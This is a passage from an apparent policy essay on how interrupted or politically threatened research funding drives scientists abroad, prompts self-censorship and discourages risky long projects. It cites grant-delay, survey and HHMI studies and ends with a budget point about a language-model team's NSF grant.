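There is older and better evidence that even a short break in funding does lasting damage. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham and colleagues (2024) used tax and university records to follow people in laboratories that depended on a single large NIH grant. When a grant's renewal came more than 30 days late, the chance that a laboratory member was no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or about 40 per cent. Roughly half of these people seemed to have left the country for good. The gaps came from ordinary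 delays, so the study doesn't measure the effects of political pressure, but OMB's 90-day suspensions could last three times as long as that 30-day threshold.

The most direct evidence on self-censorship comes from an earlier political dispute over NIH grants for research on sexual behaviour. In 2003 some members of Congress attacked the grants, and the House came within two votes of cutting off several of them. The sociologist Joanna Kempner later surveyed scientists whose grants had come under scrutiny (*The Chilling Effect*, 2008). About half of the 82 who replied said they now removed controversial words from their applications, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics. Around a tenth said the dispute had made them more committed to their work.

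The survey was small and relied on self-reports, and the scientists who felt most strongly may have been the most likely to reply. Even so, it supports the claim that a threat to funding can change research, since these scientists reacted to an attack that had mostly failed. It also suggests that scientists change their wording more often than their subject. An AI team might rename its misinformation work "information integrity" or "model reliability" and carry on much as before. This harms the science less than dropping the subject would, but makes it harder for other researchers and taxpayers to find out what the government is funding.

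Secure funding seems to encourage ambitious work as well. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who depended on shorter and more closely defined NIH grants. The institute gave its investigators five years of support, often renewed it and tolerated early failure. Its investigators published 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. They also moved into new subjects more often and produced more flops, which is consistent with taking more risks.

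The researchers could not separate the effect of security from that of the institute's other support, including more money and useful feedback. The institute may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. And it protected its scientists from the consequences of failed experiments, which is different from protecting them against a change of government. But a team deciding whether to attempt a difficult three-year project has to consider both risks. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that the agency will end the grant, a project that produces results only at the end of its third year has a 73 per cent chance of getting that far. Three consecutive one-year projects under the same grant would on average deliver 81 per cent of their results. The difference gives the team a reason to prefer small, quick studies.

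The institute ended its support for some scientists, but it normally gave them about two years of reduced funding to wind down. A federal agency could do something similar on a smaller scale. For the language-model team, another $30,000 would pay to finish the main experiment and still leave NSF with $180,000 for its new priorities.
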